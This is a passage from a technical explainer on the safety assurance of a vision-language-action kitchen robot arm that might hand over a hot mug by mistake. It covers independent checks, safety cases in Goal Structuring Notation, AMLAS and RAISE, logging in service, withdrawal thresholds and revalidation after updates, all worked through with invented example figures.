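Improving the check's general accuracy has limited value, as the last column shows. If the two systems share 30% of their errors, even an otherwise perfect check misses that 30%. In the earlier estimate of harm per hour, raising the miss rate from 5% to 33.5% increases injuries from one in about 670 hours to one in 100 hours.

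A developer can estimate s from two experiments. In the first, the developer orders the arm to pick up the full mug in randomly chosen scenes, and the check's miss rate approximates m₀. In the second, the developer runs the check only on errors the policy made by itself, and the miss rate gives m. If m₀ is 5% and m is 33.5%, then s = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀) = 30%.

A scale and a camera are unlikely to fail in the same scenes. Suppose the weight check misses 1% of full mugs, independently of what they look like. If the policy errs in 10% of dangerous requests and the visual check misses 33.5% of those errors, the arm hands over a hot mug in 0.10 × 0.335 × 0.01 of dangerous requests, or about one in 3,000. Without the visual check, the rate would be one in 1,000. The weight check therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 100, compared with about three for the visual check.

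One in 3,000 is still more than 30 times the limit for the scald, but measures outside the model can reduce the risk further. If the separate shelf cuts the dangerous requests from 1,000 a year to 100, the arm would hand over a hot mug about once in 30 years. Reaching the tolerated once in 100 years would require a weight check a little over three times better, which is more realistic than a near-perfect VLA.

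### Why collision filters and force limits do not catch it

Many robots already have a filter that changes unsafe movements. A typical one takes the policy's movement and finds the closest alternative that keeps the arm far enough away from people and obstacles:

minimise ‖a − π(o, l)‖ subject to d(a) ≥ d_min

Here π(o, l) is the policy's movement, a is the movement the arm carries out, d(a) is the resulting distance to the nearest person or obstacle, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The formula does not depend on what the mug contains. If the arm carries the hot mug along a clear path, the movement satisfies the condition and the filter leaves it unchanged.

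The filter also has to make an exception for handovers, or the arm could never give anyone anything. The scald happens within that exception.

Force limits have the same gap, because they cap how hard the arm can push or squeeze, and a gentle handover stays well below the cap whether the mug is full or empty. Since the person takes the mug willingly, the arm may have no unexpected contact to detect.

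These protections still help with other hazards. A filter that treats the hot mug as an obstacle can stop the arm from knocking it over, and a speed limit reduces splashing. A developer can also connect the filter to the temperature sensor, so that d_min grows to half a metre when the gripper holds something hot. That would prevent the handover, but only as reliably as the sensor detects the heat.

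### Delays and needless questions

Every measure that runs during operation costs time, and the amounts differ enormously.

| Measure | Added time |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual action guidance | About 50 milliseconds for each sequence of 15 movements |
| OBEYED-VLA | 3.4 seconds per task, after optimisation |
| Weighing the mug | Perhaps 1 second |
| A question to the user | Perhaps 5 seconds |
| StageCraft | About 200 seconds per task |

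An arm that handles 30 requests an hour has 120 seconds for each, so it could not use StageCraft to clear the counter before every request. A person waiting for a mug can tolerate the other delays. Guidance with a second model also nearly doubles the memory needed, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB.

Slow perception can also create risk. The unoptimised version of OBEYED-VLA carries out ten movements in one second, then computes for 0.78 seconds before it continues. If someone swaps the mugs just after it takes an image, the arm acts on the old arrangement for longer than a faster system would.

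Monitors can also intervene when nothing is wrong. In tasks where only the objects' appearance or identity had changed, OpenVLA alone succeeded 98% of the time, yet *FIT-MAC* intervened in 99.8% of trials and raised success by only one percentage point. With other policies, it sometimes lowered success, and in one setting π0's rate fell from 97% to 83%. Developers should therefore measure how often a check spoils a correct choice as well as how often it catches a wrong one.

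Questions have a similar drawback. At 30 requests an hour, an arm receives 240 in an eight-hour day. If the triggering condition occurs in 5% of picks, that is about 12 a day, and with a misbinding rate of 10% the arm would choose wrongly in 1.2 of them. Asking every time the condition occurs means about 11 needless questions a day. If the person answers yes without looking one time in ten, roughly 0.12 errors a day still get through.

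The arm could instead ask only when the visual check disagrees with the policy. If the check wrongly objects to 5% of correct choices, the arm asks about 1.3 questions a day. But if the check misses 33.5% of errors and the person is just as inattentive, about 0.48 errors a day get through, four times as many as when the arm asks every time. Asking every time seems worth the 11 extra questions a day if nothing else protects the person from a scald. With a good weight check, it probably isn't, and people who are asked too often might start saying yes automatically.

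### What is left for warnings

Warnings are the weakest measure, and the arm would also need a trigger for them. The VLA can't provide one, since it has misidentified the full mug as empty. A temperature sensor could, but if it detects a hot mug, the arm should stop rather than just warn.

A notice on the counter or a spoken reminder at every handover would cover the cases the sensors miss, though people soon stop paying attention to either. The most useful advice is probably to take every mug by the handle, which gives some protection even when nobody knows the mug is hot.

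## The safety case and monitoring in service

The developer of the kitchen arm now has a hazard analysis, a catalogue of triggering conditions, test results and several safeguards. A safety case combines them into one argument that an assessor can examine. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context.

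### The parts of the argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The main parts are:

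- Claim: a statement that is either true or false, such as "the weight check stops full mugs". GSN calls it a goal.
- Argument: the reasoning by which smaller claims support a larger one. GSN calls it a strategy.
- Evidence: a test report, measurement or analysis that supports a claim directly. GSN calls it a solution.
- Context: the conditions in which the claim should hold, such as the operational domain.
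- Assumption: something the argument takes as true without proving it.

An assessor's job is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. As the German research institute fortiss defines it, a defeater can challenge any element of the argument, including its context and assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records defeaters in the safety case itself, along with warrants, which state what a step in the reasoning depends on. For example, a warrant for multiplying the miss rates of two checks would state that the checks fail independently.

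A safety argument can be weak even when its diagram is tidy. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the meaning of GSN is largely informal, so two assessors can read the same diagram and disagree about how much confidence it justifies. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

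Writing the safety case early helps to avoid this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives a worked example about an AI agent that writes code. The example supports a decision on whether to fund more work. It sets out which controls and evidence would make deployment defensible, without claiming that the agent is safe yet. If the kitchen developer sets these out before running the swap tests, the results can show that the plan is wrong.

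### An argument for the two mugs

The top claim is "the risk of scalding by a misbound handover is acceptable in this kitchen". Its context is the operational domain (one counter in a staff kitchen, where adults make requests in English) and one fixed version of the model, arm and sensors.

"Acceptable" here means at most one hot handover per arm in 100 years. The acceptance criterion set a limit per dangerous request, which doesn't reflect the benefit of a hot-drinks shelf that cuts such requests from 1,000 to 100 a year. The argument below therefore uses the yearly limit, and an assessor should check that the developer chose the unit before seeing the results.

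A hot handover requires a dangerous request, a wrong pick by the policy, and a miss by both the visual check and the weight check. With invented values:

100 × 0.10 × 1/3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0033 hot handovers a year

That is one in 300 years, which leaves two-thirds of the limit for causes the analysis has missed.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers the ways a hot mug can reach a person | The guide-word record, with a reason for every combination dropped | The team overlooked a route | A second team repeats the analysis, and every wrong pick in a pilot fits the list |
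| At most 100 dangerous requests a year | Images of the counter at each request during a pilot | People used the shelf because the robot was new | Counts from later months |
| The policy picks the hot mug in at most 10% of them | 28 wrong picks in 400 separately arranged scenes (upper bound 9.9%) | The test scenes are easier than real counters | Scenes rebuilt from randomly chosen pilot images |
| The visual check misses at most a third of these errors | It missed 4 of the 28 (upper bound 31.5%) | A new kind of scene may fool both the policy and the check | The total stays within the limit even if this check catches nothing |
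| The weight check misses at most one full mug in 1,000 | 3,000 lifts of full mugs without a miss | Someone buys lighter mugs | One approved type of mug, and a named person who checks the cupboard |
| The figures stay true in service | Logs, withdrawal thresholds and an update procedure | Nobody records errors that hurt nobody | Regular audits of randomly chosen handovers |

The lighter mugs are a realistic danger. The weight check has a limit of 380 g, based on an empty mug weight of 350 g. A 220 g mug holding 150 ml of near-boiling water weighs 370 g, so it passes the check.

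Multiplying the two failure rates understates the risk if nearly empty hot mugs are common. A mug with 25 ml of near-boiling water looks almost empty and weighs only 375 g, so the policy and the weight check can both fail on it for the same reason. The developer could add a temperature sensor, or include such mugs in the 3,000 lifts, where the problem would show up immediately.

This argument covers one hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives each hazardous event its own goals and evidence. The kitchen arm's safety case needs to do the same, because weighing a mug does not protect someone with a milk allergy.

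### AMLAS and its limits

Researchers at the University of York developed a general method for building such arguments about machine-learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety case:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the safety requirements it has to meet.
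2. Translate these into requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data suit the requirements.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. Show that the whole system still meets its safety requirements with the model installed.

If one stage fails, the developers may have to return to an earlier one. The data stage would be useful for the kitchen arm because it checks whether the data are balanced, among other properties. Demonstrations in which the requested mug stood on the right 95% of the time would fail that check.

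The second stage is harder to apply. Paterson and colleagues' main example is a detector that finds and labels road signs, so a tester can compare each label with the right answer. A VLA outputs movements and never labels the mug it has chosen. Paterson and colleagues also say they focus mainly on traditional machine learning rather than generative models such as large language models, on which many VLAs build.

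An adaptation for robots that learn by trial and error suggests a way around this. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated wheeled vehicle. A learned policy controls the vehicle completely, so the requirements for the model are the same as those for the whole vehicle, such as reaching the goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and spending no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Testers judge whole runs instead of single outputs. A similar requirement for the arm would be that it picks the hot mug in at most 10% of dangerous requests.

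AMLAS covers only the learned component. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes a companion method, SACE, whose eight stages cover the whole system in its surroundings. Shelves and weight checks would fall under SACE.

### RAISE and other safety cases for robots

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, an approach to safety cases for VLA-based cars that take instructions from their users. RAISE starts with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use and adds "safe events", the outcomes to expect when the car follows a harmless instruction. It provides one template for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as to reverse when someone is behind it, and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

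Yu and colleagues tried RAISE on SimLingo, a camera-based VLA driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator. They listed five functions and nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and used these to divide the top claim into smaller ones. The trial shows that an analyst can build a structured argument this way, but it is a limited test of the method because it involved one simulated system.

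Neither template covers a correct instruction carried out on the wrong object. "Hand me the empty mug" is a safe instruction, so the arm should accept it, but the arm could then pick up the hot mug instead. A car told to park behind the white van could make the same error if there are two vans.

SimLingo's safety case has a separate goal for processing camera information properly. Evidence about binding could go there, but neither template develops that goal. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions and inconsistencies in perception to future work. The kitchen arm needs a third template for the claim that the robot either stops or acts on the object the instruction identifies.

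Other recent work on robot safety cases mostly concerns software that engineers can inspect. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a way to produce evidence automatically for four robots, including a mail robot and a painting robot. Each robot's software model has 5 to 25 states, so a program can check properties such as whether the robot can get stuck, but a VLA has no such list of states.

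*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reviews further cases. In one, a Care-O-bot acts as a butler in a house full of sensors at the University of Hertfordshire, and users create new behaviours from existing building blocks. In another, a monitor checks the distance between a simulated warehouse robot and a human operator. Neither case involves a VLA that has to choose between similar objects.

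### Certifying the model or its surroundings

The most disputed claim in the two-mug argument concerns the policy's own error rate. Some engineers would remove it because they think an end-to-end model cannot support a safety claim. They argue that the model has no specification to check line by line, that it is too large to verify by proof, and that any update can change its behaviour. In their view, only the limits and checks around the model should be certified.

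Corsi and colleagues take this approach with their small verified network. In three navigation environments, this network and a runtime filter together prevented every safety violation, but the large model still selects the object to approach. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports a similar preference in a nuclear use case, where the assurance case would limit safety claims to specific parts of the system, and hardware measures would be considered as a way to compensate for software errors.

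The opposing view is that evidence about the model may count within a bounded domain. Tests measure how often the model errs in that domain, and a developer who ignores them has to assume the worst case. The work of Imrie and colleagues supports this view, as does *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a broad survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026). The survey proposes that a policy meet a separate threshold for each safety-critical type of scene. In its example, a warehouse policy succeeds 96% of the time overall but only 78% when the light is low and something partly hides the shelf. If the threshold is 90%, the developer should not deploy the policy.

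The scald is a useful test of both views because force limits do not prevent it. If the developer gives no credit to the policy or the visual check, the safety case must assume that the arm picks the hot mug at every dangerous request. With 100 such requests a year and a weight check that misses a full mug with probability 0.001, there would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 hot handovers a year, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the weight check could miss at most one full mug in 10,000. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 lifts without a miss, which is feasible in 21 days on an automatic rig, and the result would still hold if the policy changed. Crediting the policy reduces the number of lifts to 3,000, but the developer then has to repeat the 400 scenes after every policy update.

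However, the correct weight for the check depends on whether the person asked for an empty mug or a full one. If a language model interprets the request, the safety argument still depends on a learned model. A simpler rule is that the arm never hands over anything hot and sets it on a tray instead. This requires a temperature sensor and makes the arm less convenient, but it works whatever the person asked for, so certifying the surroundings is the better way to prevent the scald.

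It is less successful for the mixed-up drinks, where the surroundings can help only if the mugs carry electronic tags or the arm cannot reach other people's drinks. Evidence about the model is admissible under the second view, but it would be weak. In tests so far, VLAs have chosen wrongly in a large share of difficult scenes, and an allergic reaction can kill. A policy that errs in 10% of cases can be credited with a tenfold reduction in risk in a safety case that has other strong safeguards, but it is not sufficient by itself.

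Yang and colleagues offer a way to see how far a safety case depends on the model, by counting the critical hazards that have a barrier independent of the policy:

coverage = critical hazards with an independent barrier / all critical hazards

The kitchen arm's analysis lists six hazards. The weight check covers the two that involve hot mugs, and a fixed limit on grip force could cover the breaking glass. If all six count as critical, coverage with both barriers is 50%. The contaminated board, the sliding knife and the mixed-up drink still depend on the policy. Yang and colleagues caution that this figure does not measure the remaining risk, because a barrier's effectiveness depends on its sensors and timing.

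### What to record

After release, the developer has to check whether the assumptions hold. Yang and colleagues propose a minimum record for every safety-relevant event: the time, the sensor data, the robot's estimate of its situation, the movement the policy proposed, the movement after any safety filter, the operating mode, and the exact hardware and software versions. For misbinding, the record should also include the weight of the lifted object, what the person did next, and the words of the request, without which an investigator cannot tell whether the arm took the wrong mug.

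Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, recommend logging near misses and "unsafe successes" as well as accidents. They distinguish four outcomes, which look like this at the counter:

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The arm brings the empty mug | The arm weighs a full mug, puts it back and stops |
| **Unsafe** | The arm carries the hot mug towards the person, returns it and brings the empty one | The arm hands over the hot mug |

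Interventions are harder to classify because if someone presses the stop button while the arm is reaching, nobody knows which mug it would have taken. For n requests with k known bad outcomes and m unresolved ones, Yang and colleagues report the rate of bad outcomes as a range from k/n to (k + m)/n. With 500 requests, no known bad outcomes and 12 interventions, the range is 0 to 2.4%. Counting all 12 as successes would hide any errors among them, while counting them all as errors would include stops that people made only out of caution.

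### Errors that nobody reports

Accident reports leave out wrong-object events that hurt nobody, and the arm's log may not show them either. If the arm hands someone a mug of cold water by mistake and they ask again, the log may show two completed tasks. If the weight check stops a wrong pick, the software may record it as a failed grasp. Staff may also learn to say "the left mug" because "the empty mug" doesn't work well, so the log stops showing the errors even though the robot still has the weakness.

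The developer can search the logs for signs of such events, such as a request repeated within a minute, an object put straight back, or a weight that doesn't fit the request. A person should also review a random sample of handovers, including those that looked successful.

The overlap between two independent sources gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If the sensors flag 40 wrong picks, staff report 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 10 / 8 = 50. The two lists contain 42 different events, so about 8 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because staff tend to notice the same conspicuous errors that the sensors catch.

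### When to withdraw the robot

Hot handovers should be so rare that counting them gives little warning. A fleet of 50 arms that just meets the safety claim's limit would average one every two years. It would have a 9% chance of two or more in a single year, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Three in a year would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but waiting for three would be irresponsible, since the first may reveal a cause that the developer can remove.

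Wrong picks that the weight check catches are far more common and give an earlier signal. The developer should set the thresholds before release, for example:

| What the logs show | Response |
|---|---|
| A hot mug came within a person's reach | All arms with that version stop handing over mugs until the developer finds the cause |
| The upper bound on wrong picks exceeds 10% of dangerous requests | The arms set mugs on a tray while the developer repeats the swap tests |
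| An arm receives more than 100 dangerous requests a year | The site enforces the shelf rule, or the developer recalculates the risk |
| The site has new mugs, or the weight sensor has drifted | Handovers stop until the developer has tested the weight check again |

How far a robot is below a safety limit matters too. Yang and colleagues describe a robot with a 1% limit on unsafe actions. At release it had 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 runs, which put the upper bound on its rate at 0.61%. Later it had 10 in 2,000, which raised the bound to 0.85%. It still passed, but the margin had shrunk from 0.39 to 0.15 percentage points. The change could be due to chance, so it justifies investigating but not yet withdrawing the robot.

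Risk can also rise without any change to the model. In another of their examples, difficult scenes grow from 5% to 20% of the work, and overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, even though the robot's success rate in each type of scene stays the same.

When an error in service reveals a new trigger and tests confirm it, the developer adds the trigger to the catalogue and the swap tests, then recalculates the error rate. Yang and colleagues warn against handling such incidents as undocumented maintenance patches, which would fix the problem in one kitchen but leave the safety case wrong for all the others.

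### What to repeat after a change

A change to the robot or the kitchen invalidates some of the evidence but seldom all of it.

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the policy | The 400 scenes; the visual check on the new policy's errors; a short test that the arm still lifts mugs in a way the scale can measure | The 3,000 weighed lifts; the counts of dangerous requests |
| New camera or camera software | The 400 scenes; the visual check; the time between looks | The 3,000 weighed lifts; the counts of dangerous requests |
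| New type of mug | The weighed lifts; the 400 scenes; the visual check | The counts of dangerous requests |
| New kitchen | The counts of dangerous requests; a sample of scenes from that counter | The weighed lifts, if the mugs are the same |

Small updates can have unexpected effects. In an example from Yang and colleagues, new camera software leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but raises its slowest response times from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past a 100-millisecond deadline. A kitchen arm that responds more slowly might check the mugs fewer times before it closes its gripper.

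The recommended process for introducing an update has four steps. The new version first runs without controlling the robot. It then controls a few robots or works in a restricted domain. Next, the developer compares it with the old version in every type of scene. Finally, the developer uses thresholds set beforehand to decide whether to release the new version or restore the old one.

The first two steps provide limited evidence about misbinding. While the old version moves the arm, the new version's proposed movements can show which mug it would approach first, but not whether it would correct itself, because the camera images follow the old version's path. In the second step, a month on five arms would yield only about 42 dangerous requests. That is enough to detect a policy that has become much worse, but not a rise in wrong picks from 7% to 10%, so the developer still has to repeat the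 400 scenes before the wider release.
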